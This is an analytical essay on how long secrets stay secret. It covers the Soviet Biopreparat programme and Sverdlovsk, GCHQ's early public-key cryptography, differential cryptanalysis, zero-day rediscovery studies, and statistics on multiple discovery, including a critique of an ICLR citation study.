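The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but not in complete secrecy. In February 1938 Western newspapers reported a speech in which Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said the country was fully prepared to use bacteriological weapons if an enemy used them first. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the civilian leaders considered the speech a gross indiscretion.

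By the end of the 1960s this older programme had stagnated. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West, where scientists were developing genetic engineering. Several of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought he cared little about weapons and used them to win money and influence. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly proposed a secret programme modelled on the Soviet nuclear one. The source is Vladimir Pasechnik, the programme's first defector, who had heard about the proposal from friends but never read it.

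A top-secret edict followed in 1971. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) dates the founding and funding of Biopreparat to 1973 and 1974. At its height, Biopreparat probably employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites, some of which were only workshops, garages or cover operations. The Ministry of Defence had perhaps 15,000 more people in its own facilities. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any Biopreparat site.

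The cover was plausible because the Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make drugs and food supplements. Another edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which gave the country genuine reasons to build new institutes.

Access required a special clearance, and officials classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons because it was illegal under the new treaty. Between 1990 and 1993 John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former senior Soviet planners about military strategy. Zilinskas found neither "biology" nor "biological" anywhere in the two volumes of results. Some planners may never have heard of the programme, but others were probably being discreet, since Zilinskas thinks some must have known about Pasechnik's defection.

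### What each side believed in the 1970s

President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. Davis writes that Western governments then transferred or retired their specialists, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. As late as 1979 a senior British official called the threat of biological weapons nebulous. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value".

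The Soviets made the opposite mistake and suspected the other side of weapons work it was not doing, much as German chemists had when they credited the Allies with nerve agents. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured former American weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had itself encouraged such suspicions in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

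It is unclear how much the false belief mattered. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the Americans had stopped but may not have told the politicians or the scientists. If so, the belief may have helped the programme's supporters win approval and recruit staff, even though some of the people spreading it knew it was false.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people east of Moscow. At least 66 people died. The facility belonged to the armed forces, not Biopreparat, so the accident threatened to expose the older, military half of the programme.

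Officials blamed tainted meat. Posters and newspaper articles warned residents about uninspected meat, police shot stray dogs, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. The story was believable because livestock in the region had suffered from anthrax since before the 1917 revolution.

In October 1979 a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published a brief report of a germ accident. The CIA recorded similar rumours that month but thought the evidence too weak to blame a weapons facility. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, describes how American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. They had held some of the evidence for months without recognising its significance. By March 1980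 the United States was publicly accusing the Soviet Union, and the Soviet news agency Tass was repeating the claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. People had kept falling ill for weeks, so the analysts supposed that an airborne release had caused the first deaths and meat from contaminated cattle had caused later ones. Meselson found no evidence of the intestinal form of the disease that infected meat would produce, which made him doubt the analysts' sources, who were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time also said he had noticed nothing unusual.

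Other scientists pointed out that spores could have escaped from defensive research, which the treaty allowed. The American government had also damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge investigators later found unsubstantiated.

In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, all of which they attributed to infected animals or their meat. Meselson called their account "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The intelligence agencies still considered it a fabrication. News of the accident had leaked within months, but for a decade nobody outside the Soviet Union could prove it, and the Soviet government kept foreign investigators out of the city.

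### Pasechnik, Yeltsin and Alibek

Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American intelligence officers questioned him at length and got their first account of the programme from a senior insider. In January 1991 a joint British and American team made the first foreign visit to Biopreparat facilities. The two governments kept the visit secret, which for a time helped hide the programme from their own citizens.

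Soviet journalists had meanwhile begun to investigate the outbreak. In August 1990 the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* concluded that an accident at the military facility had caused it.

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he privately told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and that a weapons facility had caused the deaths. A Moscow newspaper published interviews about it on 30 April and 27 May. In the second, Yeltsin said the KGB had admitted to him that military work was the cause, and he explained his long silence partly by saying that nobody had asked him.

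Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later called himself Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992. Wampler and Blanton conclude from his account that American accusations during the 1980s had understated the programme. According to Davis, Britain and the United States believed after this second defection that the work was continuing, and were certain enough to challenge Russia about it openly as late as 1993. In September 1992 Russia had promised them access to its weapons facilities, but it never opened the military ones.

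### How Meselson's team traced the outbreak

After Yeltsin's admission, Meselson could finally go to Sverdlovsk, in June 1992 and August 1993. The hospital records were missing, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate families. They also interviewed relatives, read gravestones and studied pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994).

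They worked out where 66 patients had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow zone about 4 km long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. According to airport records, the wind blew in this direction for most of 2 April but seldom during the rest of the month. Five patients who lived and normally worked outside the zone had attended army reserve classes inside it, which began on 2 April.

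Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had come through the air from the facility. The result is more convincing because Meselson had previously favoured the other explanation in public. The study established that there had been an accident, but not what had caused the release or what the staff had been doing in the compound.

The amount released was still in dispute. Meselson and colleagues estimated less than a gram, an amount compatible with defensive research. American weapons specialists thought it must have been pounds, and Alibek said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The best evidence that the Soviet Union broke the treaty therefore comes from the defectors and from Yeltsin.

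### Fifteen years or twenty

Sources differ on how long the programme broke the treaty. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives nearly two decades, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* gives more than fifteen years. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 but took effect only in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. NTI's figure fits a count from 1975 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, and the longer figure fits a count from Biopreparat's founding to 1992. Neither figure measures how long the breach stayed secret.

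| Who learned what | When | Years after the treaty was signed | Years after Biopreparat's founding (about the start of 1974) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western intelligence heard rumours of an accident | October 1979 | 7½ | About 6 |
| The Western public heard the accusation | March 1980 | 8 | About 6 |
| Western governments had an insider's account | 1989 | About 17 | About 15 |
| Soviet readers saw the official story challenged | August 1990 | 18 | About 17 |
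| The public learned of Yeltsin's admission | April–May 1992 | 20 | About 18 |

The figure of two decades applies only to the time between the signing of the treaty and the public admission. Western governments did not learn the programme's scale until about 15 years after Biopreparat's founding, though they had suspected a breach for most of the second half of that time. Yeltsin made the admission after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so most Soviet citizens had no official confirmation while their country existed. Russia has since withdrawn the admission and now officially maintains that the Soviet Union had no offensive programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas report that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme.

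The time the accident stayed secret has to be counted separately. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* lists nine years until Soviet doctors gave the United States information about the outbreak and thirteen until Yeltsin's admission. The nine-year figure is misleading because the doctors' 1988 account falsely blamed contaminated meat.

### Why rediscovery played no part

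Foreign scientists could in principle have reached the programme's technical results independently, even without knowing it existed, but no other group is known to have been trying. The United States had given up its biological weapons, and its biologists had no military reason to pursue the same work.

Technical knowledge mostly passed from the West to the Soviet Union. The Soviet programme built on genetic engineering methods that Western scientists had published openly. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also found that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design that the United States had declassified. The American government reclassified many such documents in 2001, after distributing some of them for more than 35 years.

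Nuclear programmes eventually have to test a bomb, and the fallout reveals them. The Soviets tested biological weapons in the open air on a remote island in the Aral Sea, but these tests produced nothing comparable to the blast and worldwide fallout of a nuclear explosion. Factories and laboratories were also poor evidence, since a vaccine maker could have used much of the same equipment. The accident at Sverdlovsk drew attention to the programme in a way that its tests had not.

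Quist's rate of about 1 betrayal per 100,000 cleared people would imply 0.65 betrayals among 65,000 insiders, or a 48% chance of at least one. This is consistent with a first known defection after about 15 years. The check is rough, because many of the 65,000 probably knew little about the programme's purpose and the rate is based on American spies.

Biopreparat is good evidence that a closed state can hide a very large organisation for many years, even from governments that suspect it. It doesn't show how long a technique stays secret when several laboratories are looking for it, so its 15 years of secrecy shouldn't be averaged with the figures for fission or the V-series. It is also hard to say what the Soviet Union gained from the secrecy. Its leaders could appear to obey the treaty and might have surprised an enemy in war, but they could not deter one with weapons they denied having.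 Nobody knows whether Western governments would have built better defences or restarted their own programmes if they had learned the truth sooner.

The record is also much better for the civilian half of the programme, because the defectors and most of the other witnesses worked for Biopreparat. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that none of the military officers and officials who ran the programme had ever spoken about it, except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

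## Classified cryptography and undisclosed software flaws

Cryptography is the design of codes and ciphers, and cryptanalysis is the breaking of them. Secrets in these fields are ideas, like algorithmic insights in AI, and a rival who learns one can use it without uranium or a factory. The same is true of software flaws. Ablon and Bogart (2017) found in a RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, that researchers who had discovered an exploitable flaw took a median of 22 days to turn it into a working attack. Such a secret therefore delays rivals for about as long as it lasts, which was not true of the atomic bomb.

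### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the number that scrambles and unscrambles the text. They needed a courier or some other safe channel to deliver it. Public-key cryptography removes that need. Each person has a pair of keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can unlock it. Most internet security now depends on this idea.

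In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wrote a report arguing that people could exchange secure messages without first sharing a secret key. He called this non-secret encryption. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces Ellis's inspiration to an unknown researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories during the Second World War, who had suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver could subtract it because they knew what it was. Ellis's colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical methods.

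American academics soon made the same discoveries. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a way for strangers to agree on a key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea and a better way to agree on a key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT then devised RSA. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is extremely hard.

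| Idea | At GCHQ | In the open | Years until rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret messages don't require a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, 1974; Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 4–6 |
| Encryption based on prime numbers (RSA) | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 3–4 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line (the Diffie–Hellman method) | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 |

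GCHQ acknowledged its work on public-key cryptography only in December 1997, nearly 28 years after Ellis's report and about two decades after academics published theirs. According to Baker's *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto* (2016), it released the original 1970 reports in March 2016.

Some people doubted GCHQ's claim because it came so late. An online copy of Singh (1999), *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, carries a note that Ross Anderson had questioned the claim. Diffie accepted it, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The order of the discoveries also suggests that neither side copied the other. GCHQ dates its version of RSA to 1973 and its version of Diffie–Hellman to 1974, as Gutmann (1997) noted in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* when the news broke. The Americans found Diffie–Hellman first, but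 a leak from GCHQ would probably have included RSA, which was the older method there.

GCHQ seems to have gained little from its lead. In December 1977, after the academics had published, Ellis wrote that his agency was still only considering possible applications and that many people worried about impostors. GCHQ had needed nearly four years to get from Ellis's argument that a system was possible to Cocks's method, while RSA appeared about a year after Diffie and Hellman published the same problem. Secrecy may have slowed the British more than anyone else, because many more mathematicians could work on a published problem.

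### Differential cryptanalysis

A team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. The US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. The full algorithm was public, but the reasons for its design were not.

One of those reasons was an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. Suppose an attacker can have messages of their choice encrypted under an unknown key. They choose two messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in a known way, and follow the difference instead of the messages themselves. DES mixes in the key *k* with an operation written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit. Any string combined with itself in this way cancels out, so

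(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

and the key disappears from the difference. DES then passes the result through lookup tables, which turn some input differences into particular output differences more often than chance would. It repeats the process for 16 rounds. If the attacker sees the predicted difference at the end, they can work back to parts of the key.

Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had known of this attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique and ended the United States' lead in cryptography. The NSA must have known of the attack by the time of those discussions, and may have known earlier. Many outsiders mistook the silence for a sign that DES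 had a secret weakness.

Researchers outside government worked out the attack gradually. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, began their work that year. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on FEAL. In July 1990 Biham and Shamir reported in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that they could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their later attack on the full version needed about 2<sup>47</sup> chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible to obtain.

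The technique stayed out of the open literature for 14 years if one counts to den Boer's partial result, or 16 if one counts to full publication.

### Why one idea took so much longer

Both secrets date from the early 1970s. The same small community of academic cryptographers could have found either, and some of them worked on both problems. In 1976 Diffie, Hellman, Merkle and four others analysed DES and worked out several of IBM's unpublished design rules. This gave them evidence of the secret, but they did not recognise the attack the rules were meant to stop.

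Part of the explanation is that the problem public-key cryptography solved was obvious to anyone who imagined strangers doing business over a network, since they would need to agree on keys. Differential cryptanalysis solved a problem that arose only for someone trying to break a particular kind of cipher.

IBM had also made the attack harder to discover by protecting DES against it. A researcher who followed differences through DES, the most prominent public cipher, would have got discouraging results. FEAL was an easier target. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that FEAL motivated the first version of their attack, and they mention two other researchers who carried out related attacks. Several people thus reached similar results within a few years of one another, after more than a decade in which nobody had published any. The rate of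 rediscovery seems to have jumped when a weaker cipher appeared, although two cases are too few to establish the cause.

The Americans had the technique to themselves for at most sixteen years, and possibly less, since a foreign agency that discovered it would probably have kept it secret too.

Soon afterwards Mitsuru Matsui, one of the public researchers, developed linear cryptanalysis, an attack on DES that IBM had apparently missed. It needed fewer messages and did not require the attacker to choose them. Coppersmith recalled that IBM's criteria did not include a design rule that would have given better protection against it. It is unclear whether the NSA already knew of the attack.

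### How often people find the same software flaw

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a program. It is called a zero-day while it has no public fix, and code that takes advantage of it is called an exploit. Governments keep some zero-days secret for spying, so they need to know how soon someone else will find them. Software flaws are far more numerous than weapons secrets, so researchers can measure rediscovery instead of arguing from a few famous cases.

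Two studies published in 2017 tried to do this. Ablon and Bogart obtained the records of BUSBY, their name for a private group that developed exploits. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris used reports of serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 207 exploits, 2002–2016 | 2,679 reported flaws, 2009–2017 |
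| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider finds and discloses a flaw that the group holds | Two separate parties report the same flaw |
| Period of observation | Up to 14 years | Usually from the first report until a fix is public |
| Share rediscovered within a year | 5.76% | 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android |

These rates are for people searching with conventional testing tools, before AI systems began to find flaws in large numbers.

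Herr and colleagues found duplicates for 340 of their flaws, or 12.7%. The first version of their study put the yearly rediscovery rate at 15 to 20%, as The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported. They lowered the estimate after discovering that some of the Chrome duplicates were repeat reports from the same person or from Google's automatic testing system. They still count a flaw as rediscovered if both that system and an outsider found it.

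The rediscovery rate for OpenSSL was only 3.5%, but that figure is based on 57 flaws and poor records. For example, the serious flaw known as Heartbleed had been in the code for years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta.

#### Why the two rates differ

The studies looked at different kinds of flaws. BUSBY's researchers wanted exploits they could sell to customers such as governments, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws than people who report what they find, and use different methods. Flaws that several people report are probably easier to find. But severity doesn't seem to explain the higher rates in Herr and colleagues' sample. Most of that sample was limited to serious flaws, and figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for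 finding flaws, showed fewer duplicates for the most severe flaws than for the next two grades.

Herr and colleagues could count rediscoveries only during a short window, because almost nobody reports a flaw again once a fix is public. That should have lowered their rates, but the rates they found were still higher. Some of the rediscoveries may not have been fully independent, because researchers often search where a well-known colleague has just found something.

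Both studies also miss rediscoveries that were kept secret, so Ablon and Bogart's rate is better evidence of how soon the public will learn of a flaw than of how soon a rival will.

### Testing the waiting-time model

If 5.76% of secret flaws become known each year, the waiting-time formula gives an expected life of 1/0.0576, or about 17 years. But Ablon and Bogart, who reported that rate, estimated an average life of only 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8). That average implies that outsiders find about 13.5% of the remaining flaws each year, more than twice the reported rate.

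The main reasons for the gap are statistical. The 5.76% is a median, which Ablon and Bogart found by working out what share of the stockpile became public in each year, removing those flaws, and taking the middle value of the yearly shares. A few years with many discoveries barely affect a median, but they shorten the average life. The median understates discovery even more over shorter periods. It was 0.87% for 90 days and zero for 30 days, although outsiders were plainly finding flaws. The samples also differ, because the estimate of average life uses only 127 exploits, all with known discovery dates and all either still secret or public. It leaves out flaws that developers had accidentally removed while revising their code, and flaws whose status was uncertain.

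The 6.9-year figure comes from a model that assumes a constant rate of discovery. Ablon and Bogart also estimated survival without that assumption, so readers can check whether the rate was constant.

| Share of flaws that have become public | Predicted by a constant rate | Estimated without assuming one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 4.8 years | 5.1 years |
| 75% | 9.6 years | 9.5 years |

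The fit is good, apart from somewhat more discoveries than expected in the first two years. A constant rate of discovery can therefore be a reasonable approximation for a large collection of secrets, even though it fails for a single idea such as differential cryptanalysis.

The implied 13.5% a year also falls within the range that Herr and colleagues found, so the studies' results may be closer than their headline figures. But the agreement could be a coincidence, because rediscoveries in the second study cluster soon after the first report. For Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a duplicate within a month. At a constant rate, 58% would have had one within a year, but just over 10% did. Most counting of duplicates ends early because the flaws are fixed, so the data can't show how many more people would eventually have found them.

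Some people in the trade thought even 6.9 years was far too high an estimate. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown of Exodus, which sells exploits, put the average nearer one year and the maximum at three. He may have been thinking mainly of exploits that had already become public, which would make his average too low. But software companies had begun finding and fixing flaws much faster in the preceding five years, so an average that goes back to 2002 could overstate how long a new exploit would last in 2017.

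A leak can also expose many of these secrets at once. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, including one that made the WannaCry worm possible. Herr and colleagues report that somebody else had already found and used only one of five serious flaws in that release, so the leak exposed the other four before any known rediscovery. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed, however, did not believe they had lost any of their secrets to leaks.

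## How often the same discovery is made more than once

The two studies of software flaws could measure rediscovery because each drew on records of hundreds or thousands of flaws. Nobody keeps a comparable record of scientific ideas, so researchers first studied multiple discovery by collecting examples, such as Newton and Leibniz each inventing calculus.

### Merton's cases and Simonton's model

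*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton had 264 cases of multiple discovery in 1961, and that the psychologist Dean Simonton later gathered 1,434 in a decade of searching by hand. Merton thought that almost any discovery could have had several discoverers. He argued that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation" (quoted in Whitty, 2018, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*).

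Simonton modelled the number of discoverers with a Poisson distribution. Suppose that many scientists each have a small, independent chance of making a particular discovery, and that on average μ of them make it. The probability that exactly k of them make it is

P(k) = e<sup>−μ</sup>μ<sup>k</sup> / k!

If μ is the same for every discovery, the share of multiples also tells us how many possible discoveries nobody makes.

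| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Nobody makes it | One discoverer | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Merton's view requires a large μ. Lists of examples can't show whether μ is large, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. Matt Clancy makes this objection in his research review, *How common is independent discovery?*, and looks for studies that counted multiples within a defined population.

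### Rates from surveys and patents

In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences. Of these, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, and 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. If they were on average halfway through that project, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. These scientists usually deposit their results in a confidential database before publishing, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had been working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. The 2.9% figure is probably the best available, because the database covers nearly the whole field.

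A third study looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine. For 5.6% of these words, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year, but some of those papers had the same author. Clancy considers 2–3% a plausible rate for scientific papers in general.

Patent disputes suggest a much lower rate. Until 2013 the United States gave patents to the first inventor, and the patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. The office decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, or about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from a similar period. This count may miss rivals who gave up before a dispute began.

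Clancy also estimates that at most 8% of patented inventions are reinvented over the following decade. In a sample of 1.4 million patents, examiners had cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. In another sample, examiners raised this kind of objection to 56% of applications at some point, and 32% of applications never became patents. Even if lack of novelty caused all of those failures, only 57% of the objections (32 divided by 56) prevented a patent, and 57% of 14% is 8%. Clancy puts little weight on the result. Some of the later applicants may have been adapting a patent they had read, and other people may have found the earlier patent in a search and stopped work.

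At a rate of 2–3% a year, the waiting-time formula gives an expected wait of 33 to 50 years. If the rate stayed constant, the chance that nobody else published the idea within 20 years would be 54–67%. This assumes that a project takes one year. If it takes two, the chance rises to 74–82%.

Long waits like these are hard to observe, because people usually stop looking for a result once somebody has published it. Wars and closed borders provide some evidence. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year. Mathematics also developed differently in the Soviet Union and the United States. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet scientists had worked a lot on such problems. A rival who is cut off from a secret may therefore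 fail to find it because its scientists have moved on to other questions.

### Why important ideas have more discoverers

The average rate understates how often valuable secrets are rediscovered, because more people look for a result when they expect it to matter. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only information available before work on it began. Proteins with higher predicted citations had more teams working on them. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved also received more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17.

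Hagstrom's survey and the patent data show the same pattern, though less clearly. Highly cited scientists were more likely to report that someone had beaten them to a result, and examiners cited valuable patents more often when rejecting later applications. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year. At that rate, there is a 12% chance that nobody rediscovers it within 20 years.

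Proof that something can be done attracts more people to search for a way to do it. An idea whose importance becomes clear only after its discovery doesn't attract these extra searchers, which may be partly why differential cryptanalysis took longer to rediscover than public-key cryptography.

### The long tail of multiple discoveries

Li and colleagues tested the Poisson model on four sets of multiple discoveries: Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 cases from the protein database, and 624 cases they identified among journal articles from 1900 to 2020. For the last set, they looked for highly cited papers that had displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new papers but not the earlier work.

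In all four sets, a few discoveries had many more discoverers than a Poisson distribution would predict. For example, if the average is one discoverer per discovery, the Poisson probability that a given discovery has ten or more is about 1 in 9 million.

Li and colleagues conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent events, which is one possible explanation for the distribution's long tail. Whitty gives examples of "unlocking ideas", earlier results that enable several people to solve a problem at about the same time. Around 2003, at least three independent proofs appeared of a theorem about algebraic structures called Moufang loops, and all of them relied on a classification published in 1987. But the distribution would also have a long tail if people searched completely independently and some ideas were much easier to find than others or attracted many more people, so its shape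 alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

One constant rate can't describe all secrets. Suppose half of a holder's secrets have a yearly discovery rate of 50% and the other half have a rate of 2%. The average rate is 26%, but the secrets last much longer on average than they would if each had a constant rate of 26%.

| | Every secret at 26% a year | Half at 50%, half at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Lost within the first year | 23% | 21% |
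| Still secret after 10 years | 7% | 41% |
| Expected life of a new secret | 3.8 years | 26 years |
| Expected further life of a secret that has lasted 10 years | 3.8 years | About 50 years |

The first year looks almost the same in both cases, so a holder could easily use the wrong model. In the mixed case, a secret that has survived ten years is almost certainly a hard one to find. A milder mixture of easy and hard flaws could explain the extra early discoveries in Ablon and Bogart's data.

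The long tail is better established than the claim in Li and colleagues' subtitle that breakthroughs are "multiple, not singular", because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. One of their examples pairs Watson and Crick's model of DNA with Rosalind Franklin's work, but Watson and Crick had seen some of her data, so the discoveries were not independent. Historians may have searched harder for the co-discoverers of famous results, which would lengthen the tail in Merton's and Simonton's lists, but this objection applies less to the protein database.

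### Finding multiple discoveries through citations

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn developed an automatic method for finding simultaneous discoveries in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025). Their program follows random paths through a citation network and computes two vectors (lists of numbers) for each paper. The past vector represents the work a paper builds on, and the future vector represents the work that builds on it. Later authors tend to cite papers on the same breakthrough in similar contexts, so those papers have similar future vectors. The papers that independently proposed the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass, were one another's closest neighbours.

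The researchers checked 80 papers that the method had flagged and confirmed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. But in 30 of these, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. Only the other 34 were independent, and those papers explicitly mentioned their counterparts.

In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) applied the method to 36,113 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Huang looked for pairs of papers from the same year whose future vectors had a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

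| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year and similar future vectors | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| Each paper has at least 3 citations from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Each paper belongs to an identified topic | 162 |
| Both papers belong to the same topic | 4 |

Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about a tenth as common in AI as in physics. This contradicts the common view that machine learning groups often reach the same result within months of each other.

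### Is simultaneous discovery really rarer in AI?

Huang gives no rate for physics, so the comparison has no clear basis. The closest common measure is the share of the top 80 results that passed a check. Kim and colleagues confirmed 80% of their papers, and 76% of Huang's pairs passed a test based on citations. These percentages are not equivalent, because Huang did not have people read the papers to see whether they reported the same discovery.

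The three-citation requirement accounts for nearly all of the fall from 483,809 pairs to 162. Huang had good reason to impose it, because the program has little to learn from when few papers cite a pair, and the two most similar pairs in the original pool were of papers on unrelated subjects. But only 12,831 of the 36,113 papers had even one citation from another ICLR paper, so the requirement also removes any real rediscovery that attracted little notice at ICLR. Another study searched the medical database PubMed for papers that authors often cite together and found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers. Clancy declines to treat that as a rate of multiple discovery because the search could only find papers with enough citations, and the same caution applies to Huang's 4 pairs.

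The network also leaves out most places where a rival might publish, so Huang's method can't pair an ICLR submission with a rival paper sent to a different conference. If ICLR received a tenth of the field's papers and rival teams chose conferences independently, only a tenth of the ICLR papers with a twin would have that twin at ICLR too, and the measured rate would be a tenth of the true one. That alone could make the rate ten times lower than one from a database covering a whole field. Huang also had no citation data for the 23% of submissions that could not be matched to an outside database, many of them rejected papers that their authors never posted elsewhere.

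The same-year rule also leaves out some pairs. With one deadline a year and results spread evenly through it, teams that finish three months apart would fall in different ICLR years a quarter of the time, and teams that finish six months apart would do so half the time. But Huang took the rule from Kim and colleagues, so it probably explains little of the difference from physics.

Another weakness of Huang's citation test is that it requires that neither paper cites the other. It also requires that at least a fifth of the papers citing the less-cited one cite both. Machine learning authors often cite a rival's recent preprint as "concurrent work", and the test would reject such a pair. It would also reject the independent discoveries that Kim and colleagues confirmed, if the papers cited each other. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023), which defines twin papers differently, notes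 that some cite each other, especially when a journal publishes them back to back.

This rule had little effect on Huang's figures. Huang applied it after the filters had reduced the pool to 162 pairs, and 73 of the top 80 pairs passed it. In 562 pairs from the original pool, one paper cited the other directly. Some of these pairs may be concurrent discoveries, but in others one paper probably built on the other's preprint from earlier in the same year.

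The pairs that passed are not convincing examples of rediscovery either. Among the top 80, only one pair shared a topic, and Huang calls it the first confirmed simultaneous discovery at ICLR. Judging by their titles, one paper is about the geometric measurements a robot needs to fit objects together, and the other is a benchmark for safe manipulation with robot hands. These look like separate contributions to robotics. The method therefore seems to miss real rediscoveries and to accept pairs that aren't rediscoveries.

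Huang's result shows that very few well-cited ICLR papers from the same year share a topic and have nearly identical future vectors. It doesn't measure how often machine learning groups make the same discovery independently.

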